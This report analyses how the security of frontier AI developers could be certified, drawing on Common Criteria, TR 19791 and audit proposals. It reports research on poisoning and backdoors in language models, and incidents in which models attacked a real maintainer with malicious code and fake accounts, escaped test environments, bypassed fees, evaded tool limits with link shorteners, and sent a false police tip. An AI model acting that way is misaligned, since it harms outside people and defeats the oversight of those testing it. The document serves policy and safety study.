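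*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the 250 documents at about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training run. It also notes that 100 documents were generally too few, that the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and that the largest model was much smaller than a frontier system. The experiments do not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

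*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors intended for models that act as agents. In one run, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. The measure was how often the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts:

| Stage of training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 0.2% |
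| Training on example answers | 22.5% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 24.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.0% |

An evaluator who tested the model after pretraining would have found almost no sign of the backdoor. The later stages, which developers use to make a model helpful and safe, made it usable. The exact figures may not be reliable because they come from a single run, but the pattern is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to approve a model at one stage and trust it at the next.

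Poisoning can also make a model worse without any trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments in which models of four sizes were trained on data containing gibberish or unexpected French and then tested on clean text. Ordinary tests may reveal this kind of general damage, but they are much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

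A poisoned model could therefore pass the evaluations described for all the later boundaries. Its hash would match, the serving stack would work correctly, and the model would refuse every request on the laboratory's list. If the backdoor produced content that a misuse classifier screens for, the classifier might block it, but this would not show that the model contained a backdoor.

Drawing the boundary around the cluster does not solve the problem either. If the 250 documents were about as long as the others, they would make up roughly 1.6 of every million documents. An evaluator who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing one of them. Frontier models train on far more text, so the chance would be smaller.

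### Suppliers outside the cluster

An attacker can poison training data through public text without entering the cluster. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) cites a finding that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, and calculates that this could amount to 0.27% of an entire training dataset. That percentage is nearly three times the poisoned share in the agent experiment and about 1,700 times the share in the largest run by Souly and colleagues. Filters might catch gibberish or openly toxic text but would probably miss documents that plant a false belief.

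Configuration management would record the poisoned page as an authorised item that arrived through the proper channel. If somebody later discovered the poison, the developer could still use that record to work out which models were trained on it.

For some security hardware, ENISA has evaluators visit the final assembly site, where the manufacturer checks the security-relevant parts as they arrive, rather than requiring visits to every component factory. The same approach would suit training data, which comes from too many sources to inspect, but it requires a reliable test for poisoned data, which developers do not yet have. Common Criteria's guidance on isolated development machines recommends considering incoming data carefully in case it installs hidden functionality, but a training cluster has to take in enormous quantities of outside data to make the product.

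Open-source libraries are easier to check, because people can read the code and pin its version. They are also more immediately dangerous, because a malicious library runs inside the cluster and could copy the weights (T1) as well as alter them (T4). Under the methodology, developers should have criteria for accepting components from other manufacturers and should record who developed each security-relevant item. These records show where a library came from, but evaluators would have to examine the library itself to know whether it was safe.

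A cluster used to develop the TOE is a development site even if the developer rents it in a data centre owned by another company, so the evaluators need that company's cooperation to get access. Site certification could make this easier because the operator could have its data centre certified once, and several AI developers could cite the result.

### Treatment of the eight threats

In the middle column, the serving stack is the TOE and evaluators examine the cluster through life-cycle requirements.

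| Threat | Cluster as development environment | Cluster as TOE |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Theft by an outsider | Procedures checked, if the security target requires secrecy | Claimed for attacks through the cluster's interfaces; building assumed secure |
| T2: Theft by an insider | The same | Claimed in part, as limits on what one employee can do |
| T3: Copying through the API | As for the serving stack | Left out |
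| T4: Tampering before release | Procedures checked for unauthorised changes, but poisoned sources may pass | Claimed in part, with the same gap |
| T5: Dangerous help | As for the serving stack | Left out |
| T6: Takeover of the servers | As for the serving stack | Left out |
| T7: Bypassing the classifiers | As for the serving stack | Claimed in part, by controlling who can run unguarded copies on the cluster |
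| T8: Unauthorised actions by the model | As for the serving stack | Claimed in part, for models that use tools during training |

T8 can arise before release because developers train agents by letting them run code and use tools. If the cluster is the TOE, evaluators can test whether a model in training can reach the internet or other machines, but they could not learn from this how the finished model would behave with a customer's files.

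## Certifying the whole developer organisation

A developer could try to close the remaining gaps by putting everything it runs inside the boundary, including its staff, buildings and decisions about which models to use and release. Evaluators would then check, rather than assume, that the server room is locked and that employees' test tools send their traffic to the classifiers.

Common Criteria cannot certify a whole developer organisation on its own. It has no criteria for administrative security measures that do not directly concern a product's IT security functions. A TOE can contain only software, firmware and hardware, so it cannot include a rule that two managers must approve every release. Evaluators do examine door locks and staff checks at a development site, and site certification lets them do so without a particular product in mind. But these evaluations cover only development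 work, not how a company runs its service or uses its own models.

### An extension for systems in operation

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Security assessment of operational systems* (2010), known as TR 19791, extends the Common Criteria approach to "operational systems", which include people and procedures as well as technology. Its premise is that many security problems come from how people run a system, for example by applying bug fixes late or setting firewall rules badly. In the earlier file-server example, the operating system's certificate stayed valid after somebody misconfigured the firewall. Under TR 19791, evaluators would also check the firewall's settings and the administrators' procedures.

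The process works like this:

1. The system's owner assesses the risks and decides which are unacceptable.
2. It sets objectives for reducing them and chooses controls. Machines carry out the technical controls, and mainly people carry out the operational ones.
3. It records these choices in a system security target, with measurable assurance requirements for both kinds of control.
4. Evaluators examine the real system against that document, and repeat some tests after installation.
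5. An authorised officer of the organisation, the accreditor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Evaluators and the owner periodically reassess the risks and the controls.

TR 19791 provides methods only for the middle of this process, not for risk assessment or accreditation, so a developer could still leave out a threat, as it could in an ordinary security target. Having the developer's own officer act as accreditor is also unsuitable for some of the threats to a frontier model. A bank's officer can reasonably accept a risk to the bank's own systems, but an AI developer's officer would be accepting the risk of a weapon that might kill people outside the company.

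The owner can divide a large system into security domains, each of which follows a single set of security policies, and have them evaluated separately. Certified products can go into a domain without a laboratory repeating the whole of their evaluation. For a frontier developer, the domains and their controls might look like this:

| Domain | A technical control | An operational control |
|---|---|---|
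| Training | A gateway limits how much data can leave | Two people review each export of weights |
| Public service | Every request passes through the classifiers | Staff on call respond if a classifier fails |
| Internal use | Software limits what each AI agent can reach | A committee reviews a model before employees use it |
| Testing | The network blocks connections to the internet | Somebody checks the environment before each run |
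| Offices | Doors open only for valid badges | The company vets new staff and contractors |

Common Criteria could cover most of the middle column, given a suitable TOE. TR 19791 adds the right-hand column. Its catalogue has classes of controls for management, facilities and third parties, as well as for IT.

Probably few organisations have used ISO/IEC TR 19791. It was issued while its subject was still under technical development, in the hope that experience might eventually turn it into a standard. Its introduction predicted that few evaluations of this kind would take place until somebody formalised an approach. A frontier developer would probably have few precedents to follow, and its system would change faster than most. Under TR 19791, the owner should monitor minor changes and have the controls evaluated again after major ones. For a frontier developer, that could mean a new evaluation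 with almost every model.

### Auditing the company instead of the product

In January 2026, a group of researchers argued for assessing the whole company in a proposal for what they call frontier AI auditing. Outside auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the company's public products, unreleased models, information security and how it makes safety decisions.

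Proponents of certifying the whole developer organisation argue that auditing one component can easily mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine a company's best-behaved model while riskier versions exist elsewhere, such as research models, customers' fine-tuned copies or internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor could easily make this mistake with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. The settings an auditor tested may also differ from those in use a month later, and components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Finally, a company can have a well-protected API but a poorly protected training cluster, which a thief would target instead.

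The auditors would therefore examine the company's governance and computing hardware as well as its models and their safeguards. Hardware matters partly because large training runs need a lot of it. If auditors can account for how a company used its chips, they have some chance of finding a training run or an internal deployment that nobody told them about.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

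| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model through an API, with its classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Safety documents, decision records, samples of logs, and staff across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
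| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All models, detailed records of computing use, and any process or decision they ask about | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data, weights and facilities, with inspections at short notice | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

These levels differ from the evaluation assurance levels (EALs) in Common Criteria. A higher EAL means a more thorough examination of the same TOE, whereas a higher AAL also extends the examination to more of the company. An AAL-1 audit covers one system and provides only weak evidence about the rest of the company. Assurance about a whole developer would require at least AAL-2, and a government that suspected deliberate concealment would need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

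The researchers recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible at the time, although early investment might make both levels possible during 2027.

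They would also have auditors check different things on different schedules. Governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, a new release would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the API's behaviour. An auditor would downgrade or flag a certification after an important change. This approach suits a hosted model better than a certificate for one fixed version. But nobody has settled how large a change to a model must be to count as important.

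### Internal audit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about scope in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, but would give much of the work to the company's own internal auditors, who are separate from the teams they examine and report directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have long had internal audit departments.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. A model-level audit tests dangerous capabilities and whether the classifiers work. It gives the most direct evidence but becomes outdated fastest, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. A system-level audit checks controls such as access to the weights, logging and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills for this, and the findings stay current longer. A governance-level audit examines who can approve a release, what information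 they receive, and whether anyone can overrule them.

Governance is the cheapest level to audit and changes most slowly, but the results can fail to reflect what happens on the machines. The American credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 breach, but attackers exploited a known vulnerability that nobody had patched. A certificate based mainly on documents and interviews could have the same weakness, which is why Gomez and colleagues see value in combining the levels.

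Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. Employees can examine weights and logs inside the company's secure systems, while outsiders bring expertise and more credibility. Annual audits are the professional norm, but they cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual model-level audit would fall behind by about three releases. They suggest quicker, narrower reviews of six to eight weeks when an unexpected risk appears.

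Internal audit could supply much of the evidence that an outside evaluator needs. But a buyer or regulator could not rely on it in the same way, because internal auditors write their reports for the board and the public may never see them.

### When the model itself causes the trouble

T8, the model's own unauthorised actions, is the hardest threat for a product certificate to cover. Buyers care about a product once they receive it, but a model can act while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it for internal work, and some models never become products. Gomez and colleagues found that existing external assurance largely did not cover the risks of using frontier models internally before release.

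Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment as more likely to come from the company's own use of its models than from customers' use. The report also covers unreleased models and the review done before employees start using a new model, both of which an evaluation of the public service would miss.

Several incidents in 2026 illustrate the problem. The most serious took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment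 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted.

AISI then examined why this happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in a simulation. Just before the attack, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked directly, it often answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Only an explicit section telling it not to attack made a large difference, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

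Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when questioned, that they would cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it essential to build test environments where a model could not do harm even if it tried.

They also found that Mythos 5 frequently gave poor reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, which is a problem for monitoring. Anthropic had noted the danger of such reasoning when it analysed one of its own earlier incidents. Its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in that incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified its actions. An organisation-wide certificate that confirmed only that monitoring existed would give little assurance in such a case.

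AISI's test environment also shows what a boundary around the whole developer would leave out. AISI ran the test and left the internet connection open, so even an evaluation of everything at Anthropic would not have covered the environment. Such an evaluation could have covered Anthropic's decision to provide the model with its cyber safeguards off, and any conditions Anthropic set.

Outside partners caused a similar difficulty in an earlier group of incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and an internal research model were among the models that gained access to real systems after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in environments that the same partner had built. Claude's instructions said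 it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only after it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them in a second stage, and found no other incidents as serious. Random sampling would be a poor substitute for this search. If each incident took up one transcript, an evaluator who read a million transcripts at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the four.

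In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less severe cases that did occur inside the company's own operations. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune reported the same month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the police criticised the company for taking two months to detect and report it. Evaluators examining only the product would have no reason to look at that delay, since the failure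 was in how the company noticed and handled an incident.

METR, a research organisation that assesses AI risks, examined Anthropic's reasoning about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

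The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had more access for a second review, published in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Only an organisation-level boundary would contain questions like this, because they concern what the company knows about its models and how it acts on that knowledge.

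The narrowest boundary that would have contained each matter varies a great deal:

| Matter | Narrowest boundary that contains it |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5's willingness to attack real people | The weights under a named runtime, as tested behaviour |
| The open connection in AISI's test | AISI's own systems, outside all of the developer's boundaries |
| The partner's misconfigured environments | The developer organisation, but only if it includes partners' test environments |
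| Unintended actions during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use | The developer's testing and internal-use domains |
| The slow response to the false police tip | The developer organisation, including incident response |
| Weak evidence for a low risk of misalignment | The developer organisation, including its safety decisions |

A sceptic could reply that several of these failures call for better containment, a technical function that Common Criteria can already evaluate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A laboratory could treat this classifier and the network controls around it as a TOE and attack them directly. That would probably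 give stronger evidence about containment than interviewing managers.

The difficulty is making sure that every test runs in the contained environment. Anthropic reported that where it had used its own sandboxing tools, its review found no case of a model breaking out to reach unauthorised external resources. The serious incidents happened in environments that a partner or AISI had set up. A certificate for Anthropic's sandbox would have been accurate, but it would not have prevented those incidents.

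This problem extends across the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents the companies use internally. Developers are evidently willing to let outsiders look at internal use, at least in a pilot.

### The eight threats under an organisation-wide boundary

This table assumes a TR 19791-style evaluation that includes every environment the developer controls:

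| Threat | Treatment | What may remain outside |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Theft by an outsider | Claimed, including attacks on buildings | Cloud providers and chip makers |
| T2: Theft by an insider | Claimed in part, with staff vetting and limits on access | Partners' employees |
| T3: Copying through the API | Claimed in part, as limits and detection | Copying through ordinary-looking use |
| T4: Tampering before release | Claimed in part | Poison in public training data |
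| T5: Dangerous help | Claimed in part, as measured error rates and a duty to respond | Requests that no test anticipated |
| T6: Takeover of the servers | Claimed | Hardware that other companies supply |
| T7: Bypassing the classifiers | Claimed for every route the developer controls | Partners' platforms |
| T8: Unauthorised actions by the model | Claimed in part, as containment, monitoring and response | Customers' and outside testers' systems |

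Certifying the whole developer organisation means assuming away far fewer threats than under the narrower boundaries. But the wider scope does not make the claims stronger. Evaluators still have no reliable test for a backdoor, and nobody can list every jailbreak.

### The units that rules have chosen

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. This is close to drawing a boundary around the weights and the machines that hold them. The accompanying code of practice also covers company governance. Gomez and colleagues note that it requires signatories to make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how well they manage systemic risk.

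California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on the developer. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft or alteration and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The law therefore covers T1, T2, T4 and T8 before a product exists. However, the developer writes the framework, so the level of protection still depends largely on what it chooses to promise.

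New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires published safety frameworks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

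The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also applies at the company level. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check, and a company could influence the audit's scope through its contract with the auditor.

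Management-system certificates are the closest thing developers already have to a certificate for the whole organisation. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages AI. Under both standards, the organisation chooses what its management system covers, and the certificate states that scope. A certificate in the whole company's name but limited to "the API and business products" could leave out the research cluster and internal agents. Neither certificate shows that the company could withstand an attacker of a stated strength, as a vulnerability analysis under Common Criteria is meant to.

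### Whether anyone can evaluate a whole company

Certifying a whole developer is difficult in practice because nobody can produce evidence for everything. One undocumented library can stall a product evaluation, and a developer has thousands of components, staff and suppliers. Dividing the company into domains helps, because evaluators can examine the places that hold weights in depth and spend less time on areas such as marketing. Auditors can also treat a refusal to provide evidence as a finding, as financial auditors already do. But the more domains evaluators examine lightly, the more the result resembles a narrower certificate, even though it claims to cover the whole company.

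Results would also be hard to compare. One AI developer may rent its machines while another owns them, and each will have its own committees and release procedures. TR 19791 allows reusable system protection profiles, and with common assurance levels readers would at least know how thoroughly the auditors had checked. Regulators could go further by requiring every developer, whatever its structure, to make the same short list of claims. The minimum control standards due under the accord might become that list if they are specific enough.

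Vagueness is harder to avoid when certifying a whole organisation. "The organisation manages misalignment risk adequately" is much less precise than "the gateway rejects an expired key". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that people are talking about verification and auditing as if the science were further along than it is. She says companies do not make structured, standardised claims about loss of control that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, an auditor with complete access might still be unable to reach a useful verdict on the most important part of T8.

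Her objection applies less to claims about theft or containment, where evaluators know more about what to test. It also doesn't rule out claims that need a wide boundary but can still be precise, such as "every usable copy of these weights is in one of the listed environments" or "no model runs with tools and internet access outside the listed systems". A single unlisted usable copy would disprove the first claim, and evaluators could look for violations of either by comparing the list with storage records, network traffic and the company's chip use.

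## Testing whether a boundary is too narrow

A developer that cannot have its whole organisation evaluated must exclude something, possibly what its customers care about most. The result would be a hollow certificate, one that is valid but does not cover what its readers rely on. This can happen even if the developer obeys the standard's rule against misrepresenting a partial evaluation, because buyers may not read the security target, even if it discloses every exclusion.

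### How a certificate becomes hollow

Patel sorts the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes, ordered from the first draft of the security target to the years after certification. He includes only failures that recur across vendors, that surface at an identifiable step of the evaluator's work, and that a product team could have prevented. Several classes explain how a valid certificate can mean little.

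A boundary may be too narrow simply because the vendor excluded part of the product. It is harder to notice when the vendor delegates security functions to something outside the boundary. In Patel's example, the security target leaves authentication to the customer's user directory, so the evaluators assume that it works. Each delegation may be reasonable, but together they can leave too much untested. The developer of a hosted model could leave key storage and building security to its cloud provider, logins to a directory service, and staff vetting to its personnel department. Evaluators would then have little left to test about whether the weights could be stolen.

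A certificate can also describe settings that hardly anyone uses. Vendors often explain the evaluated configuration in a separate Common Criteria supplement, and administrators who work from the ordinary manual can run a certified product for years without knowing the supplement exists. Some settings are lost when the device restarts. Administrators who do set up the evaluated configuration may later change it, for example by enabling an old encryption method for one customer. With a hosted model, the customer has no settings to get wrong, but the developer may be running a different classifier or a quantised version that no laboratory tested.

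A certificate provides little assurance if the evaluation assumes a weak attacker, even if the boundary encloses everything. Evaluations based on a protection profile assume an attacker with only basic attack potential, although Patel notes that certified products tend to attract much stronger ones. The laboratory starts by searching public sources for known flaws, which requires knowing what the product contains. If the vendor does not mention an outdated software library, the evaluators cannot look up its flaws.

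A boundary can also be too broad, so that the evaluation stalls for lack of evidence. According to Patel, both mistakes happen because nobody asks early enough whether the vendor can produce evidence for everything inside the boundary. A marketing department wants to certify as much as possible, or a consultant looks for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate, and the boundary then moves during the evaluation. Certifiers do sometimes object to a narrow boundary. The revision history of one security target, published by the Canadian scheme in 2015, includes the entry "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs", where ORs are formal observations that the vendor has to answer.

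Patel's study is good evidence that these mechanisms exist, but it is qualitative and gives no figures for how often they occur, so it cannot show what share of certificates are hollow. His experience comes from one laboratory under the American scheme between 2019 and 2021, mostly in testing cryptography, and he says that vulnerability analysis is the class he has the least hands-on experience with. Client confidentiality also kept him from describing any evaluation he took part in, so his named examples all come from public documents.

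### Windows 2000 in a benign environment

Windows 2000 received its certificate in October 2002, at EAL4 with an added requirement for fixing flaws. The evaluation was substantial. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the laboratory ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations and wrote more tests where it thought Microsoft's were missing or inadequate.

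The assumptions were equally substantial. The report describes the intended surroundings as "a relatively benign environment", where all information is equally sensitive and every user is cleared for that level. The evaluation did cover users who try to get around the controls, but it assumed that administrators were honest and competent, that only authorised people could get physically near the machines, and that the whole network operated under the same rules and a single management. The certificate covered three editions of the software, each with Service Pack 3 and one particular fix. The Register (2002) noted that the evaluated configuration consisted entirely of Windows 2000 systems.

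A company with a closed office network might have met these conditions, but one that put its server on the internet would have struggled to, because nobody manages the internet as a single network. Many buyers probably wanted to know how secure Windows would be when strangers could reach it over the internet, and they could learn very little about that from the certificate.

The press release gave a different impression. Its headline, copied to a cryptography mailing list in a message signed jim, included the words "Achieves Highest Level of Security Evaluation". The scale goes up to EAL7, although EAL4 was the highest level that commercial laboratories evaluated under the American programme. On the same list, Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, objected to the protection profile's description of its environment as having a "moderate" level of risk. He thought the Common Criteria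 community had modestly exaggerated what the levels achieve because it was so worried about making assurance look impossibly difficult. A later reply, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), complained that people kept citing his criticism as if it had discredited the Common Criteria, but agreed that people often overstate what an assurance level shows about a product's security.

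### A tamper-proof box with unevaluated software

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a failure of scope in the IBM 4758, a product that banks used to guard their cryptographic keys. The 4758 was certified at the highest level of FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic modules. A thief opening the case would have had to get past several layers of protective mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

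The evaluators had not examined the software that decided how keys could leave the module. This software was supposed to make sure that no single person could learn a sensitive key. Researchers found a way around it in 2001:

1. The module protected its important keys, which were 112 bits long, by encrypting them under another 112-bit key before export. It also supported older 56-bit keys, which are short enough to find by trying every possibility.
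2. The attacker asked the module to generate two 56-bit keys and found both by trial, which took two days.
3. A 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves, and the software did not tie the halves together. The attacker could therefore join the two known keys into a 112-bit key that the module accepted.
4. The attacker had the module export the bank's other keys under this one, and decrypted them.

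The mesh and the sensors worked throughout. A frontier developer could make a similar mistake by certifying the protected hardware that holds the weights while leaving out the key server, which controls where the key to those weights may go.

### Certified software with an AI feature

The Swedish firewall maker Clavister (2025) announced on 4 March that its "latest AI-powered software", cOS Core 15, had achieved EAL4+ certification. It described the addition of AI-based threat detection as a major advance. The chief executive said the certification "validates the security, reliability, and robustness of our firewall technology", then immediately discussed the new AI functions.

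Clavister later clarified publicly that the AI functionality "does not, in itself, constitute part of" the security target. The certified software included AI, but nobody had evaluated the AI for the certificate.

The problem was the announcement, not the certificate, and a buyer could easily have missed the correction. According to the copy held by sec-certs, the certificate applies only to a specific version in its evaluated configuration and together with the complete certification report. A firewall vendor may have good reasons to certify traffic filtering and leave out a new detection feature. NATO's *Clavister cOS Core v15* (2025), an entry in the alliance's catalogue of security products, describes the software as the firmware behind two whole product families. That is accurate, but it doesn't help a reader work out which functions the laboratory tested.

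The same thing could easily happen with a frontier model. The headline could naturally read "Certified AI assistant" even if the certificate covered only the login page and the encrypted connection.

### When the boundary is right and the product still fails

A wider boundary would not have helped in every case. For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two models of the terminals on which British shoppers typed their PINs, for less than $20 each. At the time, British bank cards and terminals exchanged the PIN and card details unencrypted. Anyone who could read that traffic could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it to withdraw money.

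Both terminals had switches or contacts to detect opening, and one also had a dense sensor mesh to detect drilling. But the Ingenico i3300 had a compartment at the back for optional cards, and from there the researchers could reach the data line with a bent paperclip. On the other terminal, the Dione Xtreme, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for a BBC programme and recorded a journalist's PIN without setting off the alarm.

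Visa had approved both terminals, although neither met any of its four criteria, any one of which would have been enough. One criterion was that installing a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. That profile specifically required the terminal to resist the addition of a device for tapping PINs, so the requirement was in scope, but the terminal didn't meet it.

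Oversight had failed too. GCHQ, the British agency responsible for Common Criteria certificates, told Drimer and colleagues that the Ingenico had been "evaluated" but never "certified". APACS had approved it on the basis of a secret report by a laboratory it would not name, so no certification body had checked the work. In their public summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, the researchers wrote that the terminal's Common Criteria approval meant "not very much". APACS denied that the evaluations were defective, said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, and kept the terminals in use.

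Scope was also part of the problem. Whether a tapped terminal was dangerous depended on the banks, which had chosen cheaper cards that could not encrypt the PIN and still accepted magnetic strips. Drimer and colleagues found that no single document explained how these choices interacted, so each designer could hope that somebody else's component would make up for the weaknesses in theirs. They also doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could have met the profile's requirement, because a criminal might slip a thin circuit board into the card slot. An evaluation can fail because the profile requires something impossible and the laboratory passes the product anyway.

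ROCA is a purer failure of analysis. An RSA key is secure because nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. A library in Infineon's chips chose primes of the form

*p = k · M + (65537^a mod M)*

where *M* is fixed for a given key length, so only *k* and *a* vary. This made the primes quick to generate, but it also left far fewer possibilities for an attacker to search. Svenda (2025), in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis*, puts the work needed to break an ordinary 2,048-bit key at about 6.4 quadrillion years on one virtual processor, and that for an Infineon key at 140 years. An attacker can rent thousands of processors and finish in weeks. He estimates that the flaw affected one to two billion chips, including those in several countries' identity cards.

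sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* links the flaw to an Infineon certificate from 2015 at EAL5+. The evaluation used grade 5 vulnerability analysis, the most demanding, and the certified product appears to have included the faulty library. The asset, the function and a strong attacker were all in the evaluation, but the evaluators missed the mathematical weakness. Nor was ROCA the last such case. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's information security office apparently contained a later flaw that let attackers forge digital signatures, and they needed new certificates with updated software.

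### Counting flaws across thousands of certificates

Individual cases don't show how common either kind of failure is. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. They wrote software to match the certified products with known vulnerabilities in a US government database. They also traced which certificates refer to one another, for instance because one product contains another. Earlier researchers had matched vulnerabilities by hand and covered only products at EAL4+.

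The researchers found that some security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, so the content of an evaluation does seem to matter. But this is a correlation, and vendors who accept demanding requirements may also be more careful in general. The matching is also imperfect. The researchers tuned it so that nearly 90% of the matches in a sample checked by experts were correct, and stricter settings would have missed more real matches.

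The method has a larger drawback for questions about scope. It compares the vendor, product name and version number in each certificate's title with those in the vulnerability records, so a flaw in a feature outside the TOE boundary counts against the certificate just as one the laboratory should have found does. For example, the database could list a flaw in Clavister's AI detection beside a certificate that never covered that feature. Separating the two kinds of flaw would mean comparing each vulnerability with the boundary in the security target, which is much slower.

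### Who pays and who reads

The vendor chooses and pays the commercial laboratory, so it has a reason to prefer one that asks fewer questions. Laboratories with high standards complained to Murdoch and colleagues that they had lost business. The researchers contrast this arrangement with the one recommended in the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Department of Defense, in which experts would inspect a system on behalf of the authority responsible for running it. Under the rules that followed, the National Security Agency carried out evaluations itself.

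Government oversight is supposed to correct for this, since a careless laboratory can lose its licence. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case of this happening. Drimer and colleagues had earlier proposed that certification bodies pay a reward for each flaw found in an evaluated product, $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4, so that careless laboratories would cost their regulators money.

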